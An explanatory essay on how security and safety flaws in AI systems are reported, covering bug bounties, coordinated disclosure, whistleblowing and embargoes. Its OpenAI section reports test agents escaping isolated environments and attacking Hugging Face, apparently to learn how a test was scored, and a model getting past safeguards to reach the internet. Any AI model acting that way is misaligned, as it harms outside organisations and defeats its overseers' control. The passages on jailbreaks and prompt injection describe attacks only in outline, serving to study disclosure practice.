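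Most reports failed the first check, typically because the participant had shown a single example of a known problem rather than a general pattern. A security engineer kept submitting single prompts that got past OLMo's safeguards and was frustrated when the judges turned them down. The judges then introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts alongside $500 for systematic failures. By the end of the first day, they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because people could mass-produce them. The engineer learned to demonstrate more general failures and left with $2,350.

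The card implied that OLMo could give legal advice, and a policy researcher showed that the model did so readily and sometimes made things up. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice. The change was useful to careful readers of the card, but it does not stop the model from giving bad advice. A lab accused of breaking a safety commitment could similarly dispose of the complaint by rewriting the commitment.

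The trial did little to test the independent panel, because the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, although volunteers helped participants argue their side. The judges found the work demanding, since some reports required knowledge of law or chemistry. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needs peer review.

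### One report for every affected company

The DEF CON trial involved a single vendor. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for reporting flaws that several companies' systems share. Finders would fill in a standard report covering the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. For bad outputs, they would also state how often relevant prompts produce them, which partly addresses the problem that all models make mistakes. Companies would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the testing rules.

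The report would then go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone who might need to act, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set its length and help handle requests for more time. This is close to what CERT/CC already does for software. Sharing reports this widely also means that more people know about a flaw before anyone has fixed it, a risk that Longpre and Appel acknowledge.

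Nobody has built the whole centre, but FLARE-AI, an online reporting system, supplies part of it. Before designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems. The shortest form, which OpenAI used for its security bounty, had 7 fields, and the longest had 53. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers did not know that the labs' own channels existed.

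FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such material can itself be a crime, a "yes" to the last question ends the report and leads to advice on contacting the proper authorities. For other flaws, the form requires only six answers but allows up to 30. Finders can download the finished report without giving their names or leaving a copy on the server. They can also send it to any of dozens of developers, databases and coordinators at once.

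Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had found before, and their complaints about ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. These tests showed that people could use the form. It is still unknown whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and labs can ignore the reports they receive through it.

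According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports directly into the system CERT/CC uses for software flaws. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at CERT/CC's parent institute, said that people who report AI flaws often tell one vendor and don't check whether others have the same weakness. CERT/CC's staff can check, assign CVE numbers and notify all the affected companies. This will presumably work better for a flaw that exposes data than for a biased answer, which still doesn't fit the CVE definition.

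In 2023, the institute set up what Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* calls the first such team. Details of the AI cases it handles can be slow to emerge. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, a representative mentioned reports of attacks on algorithms and on the supply of data, and said that all of them were under embargo at the time.

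### What AI companies accept

A good form is little use if the company doesn't want the report. Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, using product lists from the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, and another 16% had a policy for accepting reports without payment. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

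Those 48 policies treated some types of flaw very differently from others. The table shows how many explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets, often by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
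| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These are small numbers, and companies whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw. But companies usually accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs, particularly ones that threaten their own property, and often exclude bad behaviour by the model. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems.

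OpenAI has since widened its policy, though along similar lines. When Piao and colleagues did their survey, the company sent problems with model behaviour to a separate channel that paid nothing. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The programme accepts attacks in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. That threshold is a sensible way to define a flaw in a system whose behaviour varies. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information.

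The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI periodically runs private programmes for particular dangers such as biological risk. It may also reward other reports case by case if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A safety flaw is therefore more likely to qualify if OpenAI can fix it as it would a bug.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found other labs even less open to reports of jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google refers people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have nowhere to describe a method and give no sign that anyone has read the complaint. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only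 an automated reply.

A finder in that position has little leverage. Publishing the jailbreak could help somebody build the weapon, so a responsible person can't credibly threaten to publish it. The engineer with several hundred exposed accounts has the same problem.

Anthropic's rules for reporting jailbreaks depend on the danger. Its programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons pays for reports, but researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets its Claude Fable 5 model to help with hacking, without signing anything. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, but finders may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

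Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure. Anthropic opened the hacking channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its hacking abilities, so it had a strong incentive to show that it took reports seriously. That is plausible, but there may also be a better reason. A hacking technique often loses its value when someone patches the software it targets, whereas instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous. That lasting danger would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret permanently, but it is a much weaker reason to hide that somebody broke the safeguards or how long Anthropic took to respond.

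### How non-disclosure terms remove the deadline

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a vendor only if the finder is free to publish when it passes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms from two bounty programmes that remove this freedom. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's restriction covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. The company also decides how serious the flaw is, often by unpublished criteria, and the finder may not be allowed to warn another lab whose model has the same weakness.

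Such terms give a company roughly the control that vendors had before Bugtraq, except that the finder has agreed to it in writing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest here, since both work on finding flaws of this kind, but the wording they quote is hard to read any other way. They accept that secrecy is necessary while a lab prepares a fix, but object that it never ends.

One finder avoided the problem in 2025 by staying out of OpenAI's bounty. The finder had reported a flaw that seemed to show ChatGPT users other people's answers, and had received only an automatic reply. After 45 days the finder published a short notice without technical details. OpenAI's security staff then replied publicly that no conversations had leaked. They said a bug had sent some overlong audio files to the model as empty requests, and the model had made up replies. The finder wasn't convinced, because one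 answer contained what seemed to be real financial figures for an obscure company.

OpenAI may well have been right about the flaw, but the case is still informative because the public notice drew an explanation that the private report had not. An OpenAI employee, speaking personally, replied that the non-disclosure terms were the bounty platform's standard ones and that in practice the company was happy for researchers to publish after a fix. But a finder who has signed still needs the company's permission. Being allowed to publish after a fix is also little help when the company says there is no leak to fix, as OpenAI did here.

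Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements would also allow reports to governments and other affected labs. In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify all affected labs under a limited embargo, and publish statistics on how long each lab takes to fix its flaws.

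### What the schemes assume about the reporter

Longpre and Appel group AI evaluators by their relationship to the company. First-party evaluators work in-house, second-party evaluators work under contract, and third-party evaluators have no contract with the company. Their proposal is meant for third parties, but the engineer who found the exposed accounts is clearly a first party.

Outsiders find flaws by using the product, so other people can usually repeat what they did. At DEF CON, the organisers recorded every prompt and answer, so the judges could check whether a participant had picked only the failures. A lab engineer's proof, by contrast, consists of internal records, which the lab can describe as confidential or out of date.

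However, insiders can often see the causes of flaws that outsiders know only by their effects. While judging the DEF CON reports, OLMo's team discovered that the organisers had set up the model's safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with instructions to refuse instead of blocking the answer. Participants didn't know this and could only observe that their jailbreaks worked. A report from someone who knew the configuration would have been far more useful to the people fixing it, and probably to an attacker as well.

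Anonymity also protects outsiders better than insiders. Thousands of people might have found a given jailbreak, but perhaps a dozen know which accounts can copy a model's weights. If the engineer filled in FLARE-AI's form without giving a name, the managers who had already heard the complaint could probably still guess who wrote it.

Finally, these schemes assume that the finder is independent of the company. An outsider whose report goes badly may lose a reward or an account, while an insider may lose their job. A company's promise not to sue researchers for testing its product doesn't stop it from firing an employee. Outsiders can also read a bounty's non-disclosure terms and decide not to take part, but employees have usually accepted a duty of confidentiality when they joined, before they found anything to report.

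## What happens when employees report weak security inside the company

A finder who privately reports a flaw to a vendor has some leverage because they can publish it if the vendor does nothing. An employee who reports a flaw at work has much less.

| | Outside finder | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Sees what a user or attacker can see, and often has to guess the cause | Can often see settings, internal records and plans for a fix |
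| **Duty of confidentiality** | Usually none, unless the finder signs a bounty programme's terms | Usually accepted along with the job |
| **Ease of being identified** | Low, since many people could have found the flaw | High, since few colleagues know the same facts |
| **Dependence on the company** | A reward or a user account | Salary, shares and references |
| **Power to publish** | Can publish and take credit | Can publish at the risk of dismissal or a lawsuit |

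The insider therefore tends to have better evidence but less freedom to use it. These differences vary from case to case. For instance, a former employee with a new job depends less on the old one. Insiders also know who makes the decisions and can ask for a meeting, an advantage the table omits.

### One flaw, reported from inside and outside Microsoft

Andrew Harris, who worked at Microsoft on a team that responded to hacks of its most sensitive customers, had many such meetings. He told his story years later to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. In 2016 he began investigating how intruders had got into a technology company's cloud data while leaving little trace. He found a weakness in AD FS, a Microsoft product that lets people log in once and then use nearly every program they need for work. An intruder who had already broken into an organisation's own servers could copy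 a secret key from AD FS and forge logins to the organisation's cloud accounts. The forged logins looked legitimate, so the organisation was unlikely to notice them.

Harris took this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives reports of flaws in the company's products and decides which need fixing. Its staff declined to act, arguing that an attacker would first have to get into a customer's own server, and that this was the "security boundary". The term had no formal definition at the time, and former staff said the centre routinely used it to reject reports.

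Harris then went to the product's managers. He accepted that a proper repair would take time, and proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single login in the meantime. According to Harris, everyone "violently agreed" that the problem was huge and "violently disagreed" that Microsoft should move quickly. A product manager objected mainly that acknowledging the problem publicly would alert attackers, and that the stopgap would inconvenience the federal government just as Microsoft was pursuing a cloud contract worth billions of dollars. Harris recalled the manager calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

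The first objection is the standard argument for an embargo, but it soon became much weaker. In November 2017 the security firm CyberArk published a description of the same flaw and showed how to exploit it. Harris went back to the response centre, the product managers and his own supervisors. He remembers telling the supervisors, "This is probably the most important thing I've ever done in my career." Microsoft still didn't change its decision, which suggests that fear of alerting attackers had not been the main obstacle.

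Microsoft may also have sincerely thought the flaw was minor. It told ProPublica that its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched "the industry consensus", and some evidence supports this. Before publishing, CyberArk mentioned the flaw in a chat group of about ten security researchers from various companies, and the others were dismissive. Harris's account of the meetings rests largely on his own memory, although three colleagues remembered him complaining at the time and Microsoft did not dispute the details. By the time he spoke publicly, he was working for CrowdStrike, a competitor.

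Outsiders also failed to persuade Microsoft. CyberArk's researchers told ProPublica that they had contacted Microsoft staff at least twice before publishing. In 2019 another firm, Mandiant, notified the company and then demonstrated the attack at a conference. Microsoft advised customers to turn off the single login only after news of the SolarWinds attack broke in December 2020. Russian state hackers had used the flaw in that attack to steal data from federal agencies.

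But the outside firms could warn everyone else. Customers who read CyberArk's post could take precautions, and CyberArk got credit for the post and used it to advertise its own security product. Harris had known about the flaw for longer, but all he posted publicly was a hint on LinkedIn in 2019, inviting people who used AD FS to contact him. He also quietly advised customers he already worked with, and the New York Police Department turned off the feature on his recommendation. An insider at an AI lab could rarely reduce the risk by warning customers, since customers can't protect the lab's weights.

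The hackers behind the SolarWinds attack got in by hiding malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates, then used the AD FS flaw to reach some victims' cloud accounts. It would therefore be too strong to say that Microsoft caused the attack by ignoring Harris. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the technique appeared in 15% (nine) of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, though he acknowledged that there were other victims. Harris's stopgap would probably have limited the damage for customers who used it.

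Smith also testified that Microsoft had learned of the flaw from CyberArk's publication, whose date anyone could look up. Harris's earlier warnings had no public date, and Congress heard about them only after he went to ProPublica in 2024.

Harris complained that Microsoft had "no inspector general-type thing", meaning an office that could investigate independently of the managers involved. One of the supervisors he appealed to was in charge of both the cloud security division and the response centre. Harris says his supervisors told him to take the problem back to the response centre. An outside finder in the same position can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has no stake in the product's sales.

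### The engineers with access to WhatsApp's user data

Attaullah Baig, who identifies himself as the former head of security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, describes a flaw there that closely resembles the hypothetical engineer's several hundred exposed accounts. He says that in 2021 he discovered that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data. They could move or steal it without leaving an audit trail, according to the lawsuit described in Insurance Journal's *Former WhatsApp Employee Says Bosses Ignored Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). He says he repeatedly raised his concerns with his superiors and that they ignored him and retaliated.

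Baig took his complaint outside the company while he still worked there. According to his lawsuit, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he tipped off the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, and told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had done so. He also filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. Meta fired him less than two months after he told Zuckerberg about the SEC tip and one month after he told the company about the labour complaint.

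Baig says Meta used "poor performance" as a pretext. WhatsApp's spokesperson, Carl Woog, called the lawsuit "a familiar playbook". The timing looks bad for Meta but doesn't prove Baig's claim, because an employee who expects to lose their job for other reasons also has a motive to file complaints first.

The court case hasn't yet settled whether 1,500 engineers could copy user data, because the federal magistrate judge only needed to decide whether the law protected Baig's reports. She dismissed his claim on 23 March 2026 without prejudice, so he could try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she ruled that he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports did not concern internal accounting controls,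 which the law he sued under does cover.

The public can't judge whether an employee's complaint about internal access is right. CyberArk could find the flaw in Microsoft's AD FS for itself because customers ran the software on their own servers, but nobody outside Meta can look up which engineers have access to WhatsApp's data. A complaint about access to an AI lab's model weights would be just as hard to check from outside.

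### Years of complaints at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had written an internal memo because he thought the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and he says human resources formally warned him for doing so. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information, and has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

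Other employees had complained since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Reuters spoke to five people familiar with the matter for a report that AsiaOne republished in November 2026. They said staff had told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to the company's main code repository could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. After these conversations, some employees thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

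OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that its main repository does not contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. If so, the repository problem could have helped a thief learn how OpenAI builds its models, but would not have let the thief copy a finished one.

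Reuters published its report three weeks after an arrest that many readers will have taken as proof of the warnings. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

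Several former employees said the discovery of the recorder did not surprise them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". Both reactions have some basis, since OpenAI did find the device and the engineer apparently had little trouble looking up the executives' travel plans. But the staff had mainly complained that too many people could read technical work, which is a different problem from a recorder in a conference room. A general complaint about weak security is hard to refute because almost any later incident seems to confirm it.

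The arrest also points to a danger for insiders who try to gather proof. An employee who opens other teams' documents to check whether the restrictions work will look much like a spy in the access logs. If the company responds to the warning by restricting access, as it probably should, fewer employees will be able to notice the next weakness.

OpenAI now seems to be acting on the complaints. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments in which it tested models, and that the company says its internal tools now get regular reviews. In November it announced that it would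 bring in outside researchers and more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws. The engineers were reassigned years after the first complaints but only about a month after some of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, and the attack probably did more than the complaints to change minds.

### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

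Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them on 29 September, in an article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

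This is stronger evidence than Harris's or Baig's account because the reporters read the emails. The response was also almost the same as the one the managers gave the hypothetical engineer. In both cases, the people in charge said that the launch came first and did not deny that the problem was real.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. According to a Chinese account of the Times article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), he also acknowledged that OpenAI needs to improve its security practices faster. He said the company had slowed some of its AI development.

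Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since someone would still have had to notice the alarm and stop the agents in time. But later evidence suggests the monitoring was poor. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. When the company looked back, it found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time, which is unsurprising given the two employees' warning.

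The attack also shows a limit of the comparison with ordinary software. Microsoft's customers would have suffered from the AD FS flaw and could have acted on a warning. Hugging Face was harmed by a weakness in OpenAI's testing, and a general warning that OpenAI wasn't watching its tests closely would have given Hugging Face little to act on, since nobody could have known which organisation the agents would attack. The only useful fix was inside OpenAI, and the two employees had asked the right people for it.

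### How OpenAI answered outside researchers

Outside researchers also told the Times that OpenAI had initially disregarded them. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron reported that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with help from an Anthropic model. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how Hacktron's researchers got from a bug in OpenAI's public forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless code change to show that they had gained access, and stopped without reading the source code.

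OpenAI at first questioned the researchers' methods. In a shared chat channel, its security chief wrote that it was sad they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate a flaw. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy research non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire private chat history to an attacker who had already broken into the user's device. Patrick Wardle, who led the work, complained that the report stalled in OpenAI's official bounty programme until he contacted the security chief and friends at the company directly, according to 凤凰网. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500. Pusateri said that OpenAI acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report.

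Even with these delays, both groups got further in a few months than OpenAI's staff had in years. Companies may listen more readily to outsiders who can publish, as Hacktron did, but the two sets of requests also differed. The outsiders reported specific flaws, which are relatively easy to fix, while the staff were asking OpenAI to reorganise its code and slow down its tests. The Microsoft case is a better comparison because insiders and outsiders raised the same flaw, and the company resisted both.

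Hacktron was also freer to act than employees usually are. Staff had complained for years about how much of the company's work a person could see in the main repository, and Hacktron showed that an outsider could get in. An employee who had taken over a colleague's account to prove the same point would probably have been fired.

### What the labs' reporting policies promise

Many companies have formal channels for employees whose managers don't act on their concerns. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. This followed a public dispute a few months earlier over non-disclosure agreements that appeared to require staff to ask permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent reports to regulators.

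*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late 2025 article from the AI policy news site Transformer, criticises OpenAI's whistleblowing policy as too general, with little detail on how the company would protect someone who used it. The reporting channels run through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. Most staff are employed at will, so OpenAI can dismiss them without showing cause, and those dismissed could lose valuable future payouts. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, an account the three dispute.

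Anthropic was about to publish its own whistleblowing policy when Transformer's article appeared. It had already made some promises in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the safety and security measures it commits to as its models become more capable. Staff could anonymously notify a designated officer if they thought Anthropic was breaking this scaling policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to take reports about that officer's own conduct to the board.

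Harris lacked roughly this kind of route around the responsible officer at Microsoft. However, Anthropic's promise covers breaches of only one policy, so it suits an insider with evidence of a broken commitment better than one who has found a flaw the policy doesn't mention. It could cover the hypothetical engineer's exposed accounts if the exposure breached a commitment on weight security.

Employees who report weak security also need more than protection from retaliation. A company could keep its promise not to punish Harris and still leave the flaw he reported unfixed for years.

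Reply deadlines like those in rain forest puppy's policy could work inside a lab. The security team would have to answer within, say, a week, and a manager who wanted to postpone a fix would have to give written reasons to someone not responsible for the launch. This would create a dated record of who knew about the flaw and why they decided to wait, though managers would still be free to disagree with the engineer. Smith would have found it harder to give his testimony to Congress if Microsoft had kept such a record of Harris's warnings and he had seen it.

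### The warnings that worked

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies ignore their staff. Suppose employees at a lab report 100 security weaknesses in a year and managers fix 90 of them. One of the other ten leads to a break-in, and reporters discover that an employee had warned managers about the weakness. The public then learns about the ignored warning but not the 90 that managers acted on.

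The real numbers could be even more lopsided. Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft's response centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. At just 300 a month, it would have handled more than 14,000 in the four years before Harris left. In 2017 its staff did not know which of their decisions would matter in 2020. Some of their refusals were probably right, but the press doesn't cover flaws that the centre declined to fix and no attacker used.

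Journalists' experience is skewed in the same way. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that nearly all of them had tried an official internal channel and failed before they approached the press. This is good evidence that people who go public have usually tried other options first, but we can learn little from it about how often internal channels work, since someone whose complaint succeeded has no reason to call a reporter.

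A few successful warnings become public. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because researchers had raised safety concerns. But the company made this decision after the Hugging Face attack, when it was under intense scrutiny, so it may not be typical of how OpenAI treated earlier concerns.

The cases can still support the narrower conclusion that a competent, persistent employee can report a serious weakness to the right people and get nowhere for years, even when those people agree it is serious. In the cases of Harris and the two OpenAI employees, the reported reason for delay was commercial, so an insider can't safely assume that better evidence of the flaw would have changed the company's response.

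Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for better reporting systems, wants companies to publish how often employees use these channels and what happens to their reports. Such figures would give some idea of how many warnings companies act on, without revealing any particular flaw. They would need careful definitions, since a company could count a report as resolved when it had only closed the file, much as Microsoft's centre did with the AD FS flaw. When Transformer's article appeared, OpenAI had not committed to publishing these figures. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

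## How embargoes keep a weakness secret while it is fixed

A manager who asks an employee to keep quiet about a weakness until the company has fixed it is asking for an embargo, and the request can be reasonable. Once a flaw is public, attackers can work on an exploit while defenders write and install a fix, so an embargo gives the defenders a head start.

During an embargo, everyone who relies on the system keeps using it without knowing about the danger. Workhorse had Harrold's report for 69 days before CERT/CC told the public, and a town that had known sooner could have kept visitors away from the login screen. If an attacker has already found the flaw, an embargo mostly keeps the victims ignorant. An embargo's length should therefore depend on how long the repair takes and how likely somebody else is to find the flaw in the meantime.

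### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

One of the best-known long embargoes concerned Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. An attacker can recover secrets from those traces by timing how quickly the processor fetches data. Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel chips, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. Spectre affected nearly all modern processors and let an attacker trick other programs into leaking their data. Cloud companies faced a serious risk because their customers share machines.

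Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on 1 June 2017. Its usual deadline for publication was 90 days, but AMD later told Congress that Google had extended it twice, to 9 January 2018. Chip makers couldn't repair the flaws alone. Operating systems had to separate their own memory from that of ordinary programs, browsers needed changes too, and cloud companies had to update huge numbers of servers. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers therefore learned of the flaws before the public did.

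The embargo broke six days early, largely because Linux developers write their code in public. In late 2017 outsiders saw them rushing through a change that slowed computers down, which the developers would not normally accept without a strong reason. An AMD engineer then wrote in a public message that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and gave a reason that hinted at where the flaw was. On 2 January the technology site The Register published a story about a serious flaw in Intel processors, and the next day an outside researcher showed signs of a working attack. Google and the chip makers disclosed the flaw that day, 216 days after the first report.

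By then the largest companies had patches ready or nearly ready, though seven months had not been enough to get all of them right. Later in January, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers reboot.

Those outside the group had to start from nothing. Several small cloud providers set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system, complained of "selective disclosure". Intel had not warned the US government either, and told Congress it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Even CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the publicity. In its first notice, it advised people to replace their processors, but it soon changed that advice to installing updates.

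These complaints are fair, but a larger group would probably have leaked sooner. An AI lab repairing its own network mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't have to decide which competitors to tell. It may still have trouble hiding the repair from its own staff, because if several hundred people lose access to the model weights on the same afternoon, some of them will ask why.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

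Teams in Graz and Dresden also discovered Meltdown, independently of Google, and reported it to Intel before the embargo ended. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how common such rediscovery is.

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and made public 5.76% of the flaws that the group's stock of exploits relied on. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted serious flaws that two different parties had reported to the same software maker. Of 2,679 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, 340 (12.7%) had duplicate reports.

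If *r* is the annual chance of rediscovery and rediscoveries come at a steady pace, the chance during a 90-day embargo is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(90/365). The table compares the formula's results with what the two studies measured over about three months.

| Data | Within a year | 90 days, at a steady pace | 90 days, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart: private exploits | 5.76% | 1.5% | 0.87% |
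| Herr and colleagues: Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Herr and colleagues: Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

If rediscoveries came at a steady pace, the 12.7% rate for all four programs together would give 3.3%. But the formula clearly fails for Chrome and Android, where more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Some of this bunching is probably real, since people often search the same code at the same time with similar tools, but some comes from the records, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is public. The measured figure, which was one in five for Android, is more useful for setting an embargo.

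The studies' results differ so much mainly because they counted different things. Ablon and Bogart studied exploits from specialists who supplied the kind of flaws that governments use, and they counted a flaw as rediscovered only when an outsider made it public. Herr and colleagues used reports to software makers, including reports of flaws that many people were hunting for rewards.

Ablon and Bogart's annual rate may also be too low for their own data. They also estimate that outsiders expose a quarter of such exploits within 1.51 years, which at a steady pace would be about 17% a year, or nearly 5% in 90 days. Their lower annual rate is a median across the years and covers the whole stock, including flaws whose fate was unknown or that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code.

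Neither study could count attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody. Rediscoveries by well-meaning researchers can also go unrecorded. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them in its records. The true rediscovery rates are therefore probably higher than the measured ones.

### What AI has changed

Both studies date from a time when finding a serious flaw took scarce skill. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, that the usual embargo is based on the assumption that such skill is scarce. They counted 89,749 new entries in the CVE catalogue of software flaws between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where an entry named its finders, 70% of the credits went to people who had never been credited before. Fewer than 3% of the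 entries named an AI system as the finder, but most named no tool.

More finders don't necessarily mean more rediscovery, because software could contain so many flaws, as Rescorla feared, that everyone finds different ones. Some experiments suggest that searches by AI models often find the same flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran several models twice on the same code. An average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the model found in its two runs combined, so a second run would find roughly half to nine-tenths of what the first had found, depending on the model.

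Attackers may not need the best models either. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 real flaws that an AI system had already discovered. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, whose system had discovered the flaws. They also told the models which files to examine, whereas an attacker who doesn't know about a flaw has to search everything.

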